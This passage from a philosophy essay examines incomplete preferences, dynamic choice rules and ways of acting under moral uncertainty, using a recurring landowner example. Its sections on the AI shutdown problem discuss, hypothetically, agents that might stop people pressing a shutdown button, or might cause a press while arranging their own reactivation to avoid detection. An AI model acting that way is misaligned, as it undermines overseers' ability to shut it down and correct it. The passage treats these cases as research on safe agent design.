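One reply is that the rule only breaks ties. Petersen stresses that Dynamic Strong Maximality never requires the agent to choose against its preferences. When the trust asks, the first owner has no overall preference between accepting and refusing, so she can let almost anything settle the matter. A coin toss, like her memory of the clinic, would not track anything she cares about, yet few people would call her irrational for using one. Unlike a coin toss, the memory keeps her out of a dominated result.

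This seems a good reason to think she may follow the rule. But Elga asked for a stronger account, on which refusing both bets is irrational. If the condition about the past is only a useful way to break ties, an agent who ignores it and refuses both bets has done nothing irrational, and Elga's main premise is false. So a defender who relies on this reply must either reject that premise, as Levi and Seidenfeld do, or find a further reason why ties must be broken this way.

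Another reply is that every view has a drawback. The objection doesn't apply to Elga's own view, since an agent with one probability for H treats bet B the same way whatever she did about A. The corresponding remedy for the landowner would be to have a single value function. If she has good reasons not to settle on one, she must either let her past affect what she chooses now or accept that she may end up with a dominated result. Hammond's argument presents a similar choice, and treating two owners differently because of their pasts may well be the less serious drawback.

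Other philosophers are less troubled by inconstancy. *Decision making under indeterminacy*, by Robert Williams, defends people whose responses to the same indeterminate choice vary from one occasion to another. It uses two rules, Caprice and Randomize, to link an indeterminate state of mind to action. If responses may vary, it is less surprising that two owners with the same prospects act differently, but Elga's complaint is that one of them *must* act differently from the other.

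As with resolute choice, the objection matters less to someone who writes instructions for a trustee. But she must make sure the trustee records what he has refused and what he expected at the time. If a new trustee takes over without this record, he will be in the same position as the owner who never heard from a clinic, and may refuse the marsh.

### Incomplete preferences and AI shutdown

Thornley and Petersen are interested in these rules partly because of the *shutdown problem*, the problem of designing an AI agent that is useful but lets people switch it off. Thornley's proposal relies on gaps in the agent's preferences. The agent would have preferences among outcomes in which people press its shutdown button, and among outcomes in which they don't, but no preference between an outcome of one kind and an outcome of the other. It would then have no reason to spend resources on causing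 or preventing a press.

The proposal fails if a capable agent can't keep such gaps. *There are no coherence theorems* criticizes a common argument that advanced agents will maximize expected utility because agents that don't are liable to pursue dominated strategies. Thornley denies that the theorems people cite establish the claim, and complains that the mistake has gone uncorrected for more than a decade. He considers such arguments a moderately important part of the basic case that AI threatens human survival.

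John Wentworth and David Lorell take the opposite view in *Why Not Subagents*. They argue that systems with incomplete preferences tend to make contracts or commitments that complete those preferences, and that a "non-dominated strategy implies utility maximization". They focus on *strong incompleteness*, their term for the pattern in the landowner's preferences between the marsh and the two plots, which no utility function can represent.

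Their second claim is partly correct. By Walley's theorem, if the landowner can use lotteries and avoids dominated plans, an observer can always describe the one plan she carries out as best according to some weighted average of her value functions.

But that function may not fit her choices in other situations. Petersen gives an example in the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, restated here with the plots and the marsh. Offered the large plot, the small plot and the marsh, the landowner will take either the large plot or the marsh. An observer could explain this by supposing that she values them equally. If someone next offers her the large plot, the marsh and an improved marsh worth 2 and 6, the observer will predict that she takes the improved marsh. But she may still choose the large plot, because v₁ ranks it above the improved marsh. An incomplete ranking predicts both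 cases correctly.

### Whether the gaps disappear over time

The dispute then moved to whether an agent that follows Petersen's rule would lose the gaps in its preferences as it made more choices. Petersen calls this *trammelling*, meaning that repeated choice shrinks the set of options the agent may choose.

Petersen argues that this doesn't happen if the agent knows its decision tree, because what matters is what the agent was permitted to choose at the start. For example, a hungry and thirsty mule might be unable to compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water five meters away in another direction. Once it starts walking toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it picked the hay arbitrarily and still doesn't prefer hay to water.

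Wentworth replied in the comments that this only moves the trammelling to the beginning. As he understood the rule, the agent somehow picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. For shutdown, he cares about how the agent behaves rather than what it might have been permitted to do. An agent that picked a plan in which nobody presses its shutdown button might stop people from pressing it.

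Suppose the landowner owns two identical meadows and knows that both will attract the same pair of offers. If she ends up with only the marsh on the first meadow and only the clinic on the second, she has a total of 5 under each function. Accepting both projects on both meadows would have given her 10 under each. Petersen's rule therefore never lets her end up with only the marsh on one meadow and only the clinic on the other.

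So if the first meadow ends up with only the marsh, she must accept the marsh on the second too, whatever she tells the second clinic. A weighted average ranks the marsh alone first only if it gives v₁ a weight of at most 2/7, and ranks the clinic alone first only if that weight is at least 4/7. Her decision about the first meadow therefore commits her to acting as though health had a low weight on every later meadow, even if there were a hundred.

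Petersen could correctly answer that she was free at the start to favor health, favor wildlife or accept everything, and that nothing has removed those options from her initial set of permitted plans. But this would not reassure someone who hoped she would stay undecided between health and wildlife as she went along, because she can avoid dominated totals only by trading one against the other consistently. Wentworth's complaint seems right about her behavior over a long series known in advance, but Petersen is right that her value set hasn't changed and that she could settle a separate series differently.

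Wentworth had also suggested, in his discussion with Thornley, that counterexamples to his view depend on small decision trees and would matter less in a world with many more opportunities to trade. Petersen answered that the theorems make no assumption about the size or complexity of the tree.

### Choices the agent never considered

If the agent doesn't know its whole tree, Petersen accepts that some trammelling can occur. When the farmer unexpectedly offers the small plot, the landowner must keep the marsh although her functions disagree about which is better. For trees without chance events, Petersen proves limits on this effect:

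- If new branches appear but lead only to outcomes that the agent already knew it could reach, its choices remain as free as before.
- If its preferences are transitive, it remains free to choose among available outcomes when it can't compare any of them with each other and no outcome is strictly better than any of them.
- If comparability is transitive too, its outcomes divide into classes that it can compare internally but not with each other. The number of outcomes among which it always remains free is at least the number of classes.

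The last result fits the shutdown proposal well, because outcomes with and without a button press are meant to form separate classes. It doesn't fit the landowner, because comparability isn't transitive for her. She can compare her bare field with either the pond or the playground, since both projects are better than the field under both functions, but she can't compare the pond with the playground. Her outcomes therefore don't divide into classes. The same will be true of most value sets, since any outcome that is bad enough will be comparable with all the others.

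### Passing through a worse state on purpose

Another objection in the comments concerns intermediate steps. Suppose an agent can trade A for B and later trade B for A+, an improved version of A. It can't compare B with A or A+. If it foresees both trades, it must make the first one, since keeping A would be worse than ending up with A+. Petersen replies that the agent may still end up with either A+ or B, so neither has become mandatory. The objector answers that giving up A has become mandatory, although the agent has no preference between A and B when those are the only options.

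If A and A+ are outcomes in which nobody presses the button and B is one in which somebody does, the agent will deliberately cause the button to be pressed as a step toward an outcome it prefers. The objector's example is an agent that arranges to be reactivated later under better conditions, then lets itself go inactive to avoid detection.

The landowner faces the same conflict with the small plot, which she keeps under the default rule but has to give up under Petersen's. When she can reach a good outcome only by taking a step that one of her value functions ranks as worse, no choice rule can both avoid dominated results and rule out every such step.

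Petersen acknowledges that Thornley's proposal includes further requirements, and had not yet worked out how an agent would behave if it met them as well as Dynamic Strong Maximality. One of them is, roughly, that the agent doesn't mind shifting probability between courses of events that differ in when it shuts down. In a 2025 version of the shutdown proposal, which builds on this idea, developers would train the agent to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Together with other conditions, this implies that the agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. Such an agent would have no reason of its own to change the probability of a shutdown, but this depends on the added conditions, not on a rule about rejected options.

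## Weighting the value functions or bargaining between them

Remembering rejected options helps the landowner avoid dominated results, but it doesn't settle how she should balance health against wildlife. She could instead settle that by giving each value function a fixed weight or by working out what bargain representatives of the two functions would strike.

### A fixed weighted sum

Suppose she gives v₁ a weight of w, between 0 and 1, gives v₂ the remaining 1 − w, and judges everything by the weighted sum. The two offers for her meadow are then worth:

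- *The clinic:* 12.5w − 5(1 − w), or 17.5w − 5, which is positive when w is above 2/7 (about 0.29).
- *The marsh:* −7.5w + 10(1 − w), or 10 − 17.5w, which is positive when w is below 4/7 (about 0.57).

She accepts only the marsh if w is below 2/7, only the clinic if w is above 4/7, and both if w is in between. She never refuses both, whatever w is, because the two sums always add up to 5.

Weighting restores consistency because it gives her a single value function again. She doesn't need to foresee the trust's offer, remember what she told the clinic, or stick to a plan. If both functions rank one plan above another, every weighted sum of them does too, so a plan that is best by the weighted sum is never dominated. In the example of the building plots and the marsh, she gives up the large plot for the marsh only if w is below 3/7, and the marsh for the small plot only if w is above 4/7, so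 no fixed weight leads her to make both swaps.

The drawback is that she now acts against one of her functions whenever the other outweighs it. With w at 0.6, she accepts the clinic and refuses the marsh, which leaves her 5 worse off under v₂ than if she had done nothing. The default rule would never allow this. She chooses the plan that both functions rank above the untouched meadow only when w is between 2/7 and 4/7.

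On the other hand, a small loss under one value function no longer blocks a large gain under the other. She refused to replace her pond with a hospital because of a loss of 0.1 under v₂, but with a weighted sum she accepts the hospital as long as w is above about 0.001.

### Where the weights come from

Philosophers who study moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which moral theory is right, call this approach *maximizing expected choiceworthiness*. A theory's choiceworthiness function gives each option a number for how strongly the theory supports it, and the agent weights each theory by her credence in it. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) describes this approach as the most popular theory of how to act under moral uncertainty.

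Equal weights are meaningful only if the two value functions share a unit. If the landowner has equal credence in v₁ and v₂, it seems natural to set w at 0.5, and with that weight she would accept the clinic. But she would refuse it if all the v₂ numbers were a thousand times larger.

Philosophers disagree about whether moral theories share a scale. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, compare absolutist deontology, which sorts acts into permitted and forbidden, with scalar utilitarianism, which only ranks outcomes as better or worse. They report that many philosophers find it implausible that both theories measure acts on one universal scale. The problem may be easier for the landowner if she cares about both health and wildlife, since she can ask how much of one she would give up for the other. It is harder if v₁ and v₂ are rival accounts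 of what she ought to value, because neither account contains an exchange rate with the other.

One workaround is to rescale the functions so that each has the same range between its best and worst options. The result depends on which options she uses to set the range. If she rescales for each offer separately, accepting the clinic gains 1 under v₁ and loses 1 under v₂, so at equal weights it ties with refusing. The marsh offer also ties, so she may refuse both and end up with the dominated plan again. If she rescales once for all four plans, v₁ has a range of 20 and v₂ a range of 15. This is equivalent to w = 3/7, and she accepts both offers.

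Adding a terrible option can also change the weights. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine a grant-maker, Abdullah, who is unsure whether to count the welfare of all sentient creatures or only that of humans.

| Proposal | All sentient creatures count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
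| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

If he considers only the first three proposals, gives the two theories equal weights, and scales them to the same range, he funds the disease program. Adding the rat experiment widens the first theory's range from 10 to 70 points, so each point counts for less after scaling, and he funds cash transfers instead. Yet the rat experiment is dominated, since it is worse than cash transfers under both theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest avoiding this problem by measuring the range only across options that are not dominated.

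If the theories share a fixed scale, a theory with enormous numbers can determine every choice even when its weight is tiny. In another of their examples, a woman who is almost sure that insects feel nothing devotes her life to them because there are about 10¹⁹ of them. Philosophers call this *fanaticism* and disagree about whether it is a mistake. Under the default rule, such a value function could block any change, however small its numbers, but never force one. In a weighted sum, it can do both if its numbers are large enough.

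### A parliament of moral theories

Bargaining does not require a common scale. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops a proposal that the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006. The agent imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates negotiate, trade votes, and propose compromises, then vote.

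Newberry and Ord favor *proportional chances voting*, under which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. Even a large majority then has a reason to offer the minority a compromise. But a lottery could select an option that almost nobody supports. To avoid this, they suggest that the delegates bargain as if a lottery would decide, and that the agent then choose the option with the most votes.

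Newberry and Ord illustrate the parliamentary approach with Kira, who is choosing dinner. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, which favors the pork pie, and 30% that the welfare of vertebrates matters too, which favors linguine with clams. She has 10% credence that all animals matter, which favors lentil curry, and 20% in a rule against eating pork, which permits the linguine or the curry. She would have the pie if she followed the theory she finds most probable, and the linguine if she chose the dish most likely to be permissible. They think her parliament would probably settle on the curry, because no delegate would strongly object to it.

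They also argue that weighted sums select compromises too rarely. Suppose one option is worth 10 under the first theory and 0 under the second, another is worth 0 under the first and 10 under the second, and a compromise is worth 6 under each. A weighted sum selects the compromise only if both weights are between 0.4 and 0.6. This criticism is fair for a compromise worth 6, but less so for one worth 4, like the landowner's pasture, because both functions rank it below a coin toss between the other two options. Proportional chances voting would not select the pasture either if the two sides had equally many delegates, since each side could expect 5 by refusing to compromise.

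A parliament's majority preferences can also form a cycle. With three equally credible theories, two thirds of the delegates might prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Newberry and Ord call this a major theoretical defect. An agent that made each trade by majority vote could pay a fee at every step and end up with the option it started with. This can't happen if every trade requires a unanimous vote.

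### The Nash bargain

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace the vote with a formula that the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining between people. It starts from a *disagreement point*, which is what happens if the parties reach no agreement. Let d₁ and d₂ be its values under v₁ and v₂, and let p₁ and p₂ be the agent's credences in the two functions. Among the options that leave neither party below the disagreement point, the Nash bargain is the option x that maximizes

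(v₁(x) − d₁)^p₁ × (v₂(x) − d₂)^p₂

Multiplying all the v₂ numbers by a thousand also multiplies the result for every option by a thousand, so the choice stays the same.

Suppose the landowner has equal credence in her two value functions and takes the untouched meadow, worth 0 under both, as the disagreement point. The clinic alone is worse than the meadow under v₂, and the marsh alone is worse under v₁. Accepting both projects gains 5 under each function, and no lottery over the four plans gives a higher product of gains, so the bargain is to accept both.

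The Nash bargain selects both projects as long as her credence in v₁ is between 2/7 and 4/7, and so does a weighted sum. Outside that range the two methods differ. At a credence of 0.8, a weighted sum selects the clinic alone, which is worth 12.5 under v₁ and −5 under v₂. The Nash bargain is a lottery with about a 73% chance of both projects and a 27% chance of the clinic alone, and its expected value is 7 under v₁ and 2.3 under v₂. Bargaining from the default therefore prevents an expected loss under either function, but the lottery can still select the clinic alone, which is a loss under v₂.

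The disagreement point does much of the work here, and it is hard to say what it should be. Two people who fail to agree go their separate ways, but value functions in one agent have nowhere to go. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider three candidates:

- the result of doing nothing
- a lottery that selects each theory's favorite option with a probability equal to the agent's credence in that theory
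- the *anti-utopia point*, which combines the lowest value that each theory assigns to any available option, even if no single option is that bad under every theory.

### How the offers are bundled

If the landowner applies bargaining to the clinic alone, starting from the untouched meadow, no deal is possible, because any chance of building the clinic has a negative expected value under v₂. When the trust asks about the marsh, any chance of it is likewise unacceptable under v₁. She ends up with neither project, as she does under the default rule. For single offers like these, the default rule is equivalent to a separate Nash bargain over each offer, with doing nothing as the disagreement point.

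If gains are measured from the anti-utopia point, she tosses a coin instead. Under v₁, the worst response to the clinic is refusing, which is worth 0. Under v₂, it is accepting, which is worth −5. Accepting therefore gains 12.5 under v₁ and nothing under v₂, while refusing gains nothing under v₁ and 5 under v₂. At equal credences, the product of the two gains is highest when she accepts with a probability of one half. The same is true of the marsh, so she has a one in four chance of refusing both.

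| Method, with equal credences | Each offer separately | Both offers together |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, w fixed at 0.5 | accepts both | accepts both |
| Nash bargain, disagreement means doing nothing | refuses both | accepts both |
| Nash bargain from the anti-utopia point | tosses a coin for each | accepts both |
| Proportional chances voting | gives each an even chance | accepts both |

In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny has to decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in a utilitarian theory, under which the donation matters more, and a commonsense theory, under which not killing matters more. If she bargains over the two choices together, each theory decides the choice that matters more under it, so she lets the two die and gives the money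 to reducing extinction risk. This outcome is worth 9 under both theories. If she bargains over the choices separately, she tosses a coin for each and has a one in four chance of killing one person and giving to the homeless, which is worth −9 under both.

They count this against bargaining. They argue that nobody can bargain over every choice of a lifetime at once, so a usable theory should give the same answer for many ways of dividing up decisions. Weighted sums pass this test if the weights are fixed and the moral issues are separable. In 2019 they tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of the weighted sum. The published version, as Kaczmarek and colleagues quote it, softens this to "neither is it clearly inferior".

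Newberry and Ord acknowledge the same problem for their parliament. If it makes narrow decisions one at a time, it can choose a dominated series of options, because delegates can't give way on a decision they care little about in exchange for getting their way on a later one that matters more to them. A single decision about everything would solve this, but it would be too complex to offer practical guidance. They recommend using common sense to choose which decisions to bring to the parliament.

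Kaczmarek and colleagues give a more definite answer. In their version, the moral theories are like traders in a market, each owning a share of the agent's resources in proportion to her credence in it. When she can't divide a choice, each theory has a lottery ticket that may entitle it to decide. They propose that the agent should bargain over whatever plans she can decide on now, a view they call *decisionism*. Almost anyone in Jenny's position can decide on both choices at once, so they think she should bargain over them together. By the same reasoning, a landowner who knows about both offers should decide on both when the clinic asks.

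This seems right for two offers, but it makes what she ought to do depend on how well she can plan. If she can plan for only one offer at a time, she may refuse both, while a neighbor who plans better has to accept both. Decisionism also can't help her if she has never heard of the trust, whereas fixed weights can. Even after she strikes the bargain, she still has to keep it when the trust asks.

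Nash bargaining can also create a new inconsistency. Suppose the landowner must choose between selling her pasture for a clinic (10 and 0) and restoring the wetland (0 and 10), with 0 and 0 as the disagreement point. At equal credences, the Nash bargain is a fair coin toss. If the clinic wins the toss and she bargains again before selling, the problem is unchanged, so she tosses again, and could keep tossing forever. A weighted sum never ranks a coin toss above both of its possible results. Nash bargaining differs because it violates the independence axiom, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show.

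### Hare's puzzle

Gustafsson's argument for complete preferences relies on money pumps. Another argument for completeness involves no series of choices and developed from a puzzle in Hare's *Take the Sugar* (2010).

In a version of the puzzle with the landowner's holdings, a coin toss has decided which of two sealed envelopes contains the deed to the small plot (4 and 1) and which contains the deed to the marsh (1 and 5). The left envelope also contains money worth 0.5 under each function. The landowner can take one envelope without looking inside.

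The left envelope seems better because it offers the same chances of the same holdings, plus the money. Its expected values are 3 and 3.5, compared with 2.5 and 3 for the right one. But she knows that if she looked inside both, her functions would disagree about which is better. If the plot is on the left, v₂ ranks the marsh on the right higher, and if the marsh is on the left, v₁ ranks the plot on the right higher. So if one gamble can be better than another only when it gives a better result in at least one state of the world, the left envelope isn't better.

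Hare rejects that principle, but the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield and others accept it. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson favor taking the money. They defend *Stochastic Dominance*, the principle that an agent must prefer one gamble to another if it gives her the same chances of outcomes she prefers. The landowner must also take the left envelope if she follows the expected-value comparisons on which her value functions agree.

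### The dominance argument against incompleteness

In *Share the Sugar* (2024), later retitled *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears build a stronger argument from a similar case with two people. They suppose that an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, and that slightly improving the artist's life doesn't change this. In the first lottery, a coin flip decides which person becomes an artist and which a banker. In the second, both get the improved artist's life if the coin lands heads, and both become bankers if tails.

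Their argument relies on two main principles:

- *Negative Dominance:* one lottery is better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one possible outcome of the other.
- *Personal Good:* if a lottery gives some people unambiguously better prospects than another, and everyone else equally good ones, it is better overall. The principle applies only if each person is equally likely to exist in both lotteries.

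The second lottery gives each person an even chance of the improved artist's life or the banker's life. The first offers the ordinary artist's life in place of the improved one, so by Personal Good the second is better. But one artist and one banker seem incomparable both with two improved artists and with two bankers, so by Negative Dominance the second lottery is not better. Tarsney and colleagues conclude that anyone who accepts both principles and some modest background assumptions must deny that the two lives are incomparable.

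Negative Dominance is harder to reject than the principle in Hare's puzzle. It compares every possible outcome of one lottery with every possible outcome of the other, not just outcomes in the same state. So it doesn't count against taking the money in the envelope case, because the plot with the money is better than the same plot without it. Unlike the principle in Hare's puzzle, it is consistent with Stochastic Dominance.

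The landowner's holdings can illustrate what the argument means for a value set. Suppose that she has two daughters, that v₁ and v₂ are rival accounts of what is good for each daughter, and that the values for the two daughters are added together.

| Lottery | Heads | Tails | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One daughter gets the small plot and the other the marsh | 5 and 6 | 5 and 6 | 5 and 6 |
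| Both get large plots (heads) or both get marshes (tails) | 10 and 4 | 2 and 10 | 6 and 7 |

Both functions rank the second lottery higher, as Personal Good requires. But the functions don't agree that either of its outcomes is better than 5 and 6, so her ranking violates Negative Dominance.

Tarsney and colleagues defend Negative Dominance by considering someone who knows all the chances and how all the outcomes compare. If no outcome of the second lottery is better than any outcome of the first, they think no reason for choosing the second could outweigh her reasons for choosing the first. But the landowner can answer that both value functions support the second lottery, though because of different outcomes. Under v₁ the possible gain if the coin lands heads outweighs the possible loss if it lands tails, and under v₂ the possible gain from tails outweighs the possible loss from heads.

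They accept that rejecting Negative Dominance is the most natural reply for people who believe in incomparability, especially those who understand it as indeterminacy between complete rankings. A value set closely fits that description. The argument therefore doesn't force the landowner to complete her preferences. But if she rejects Negative Dominance, she can't also side with Schoenfield about the envelopes, since Hare's principle implies Negative Dominance.

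In a solo paper, Lederman shows that if preferences are incomplete on a sufficiently rich domain, Negative Dominance conflicts with the independence axiom. The landowner keeps independence, but someone who wants to keep Negative Dominance can adopt a consistent theory Lederman constructs, which drops independence instead.

Her choice has the same drawback over time as the soil test did. If the first lottery is her default and she can still return to it after the toss, she will return to it whichever way the coin lands.

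### Completeness or coordination

The losses over a series of choices may show only that the landowner needs to coordinate those choices. If she decides on both offers for the meadow together, she avoids the dominated result without any change to v₁ or v₂. People with complete but conflicting preferences have the same problem with each other. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a donor, Jane, who is torn between a theory that favors creating more happy people and one that opposes creating any. If she spends half of her money according to each theory, one half pays for fertility treatment and the other for contraception, and they cancel out. Spending everything on bed nets against malaria would have been better according to both theories. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of problem an "Each-We Dilemma". Two donors who wasted their money this way would have a reason to make a deal,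 but nobody would infer that they must share one set of values.

Defenders of completeness can reply that coordination, taken far enough, amounts to having fixed weights. Suppose the landowner settles two problems by separate bargains. In the first, she gave up 4 under v₁ for the last unit she gained under v₂. In the second, she gave up 4 under v₂ for the last unit she gained under v₁. If she can undo both of these last steps, she loses 1 and recovers 4 under each function, a net gain of 3. When she can make small adjustments like these in every problem, she avoids dominated totals only by trading health against wildlife at the same rate in all of them. In the veto model of *Why Not Subagents*, artificial agents face a similar pressure to complete their preferences.

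This is a good argument for using one exchange rate, but it doesn't show that her values already contained one. Any weight between 0 and 1, used throughout, protects her from dominated plans on the meadow. With 0.2 she would favor wildlife and with 0.7 she would favor health, but she would be equally consistent with either. If her values were complete, there would be a correct weight that she could get wrong, and the losses from dominated plans give her no evidence of what it is.

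An exchange rate that she adopts for coordination works only if she and anyone who acts for her keep to it. If one trustee used 0.2 for one meadow and another used 0.7 for an identical one, the first would accept only the marsh and the second only the clinic, which is a dominated combination. She can revise the rate if she comes to see her values differently, but if she keeps switching it back and forth, she may pay repeatedly to undo her own trades, as she did with the orchard and the woodland.
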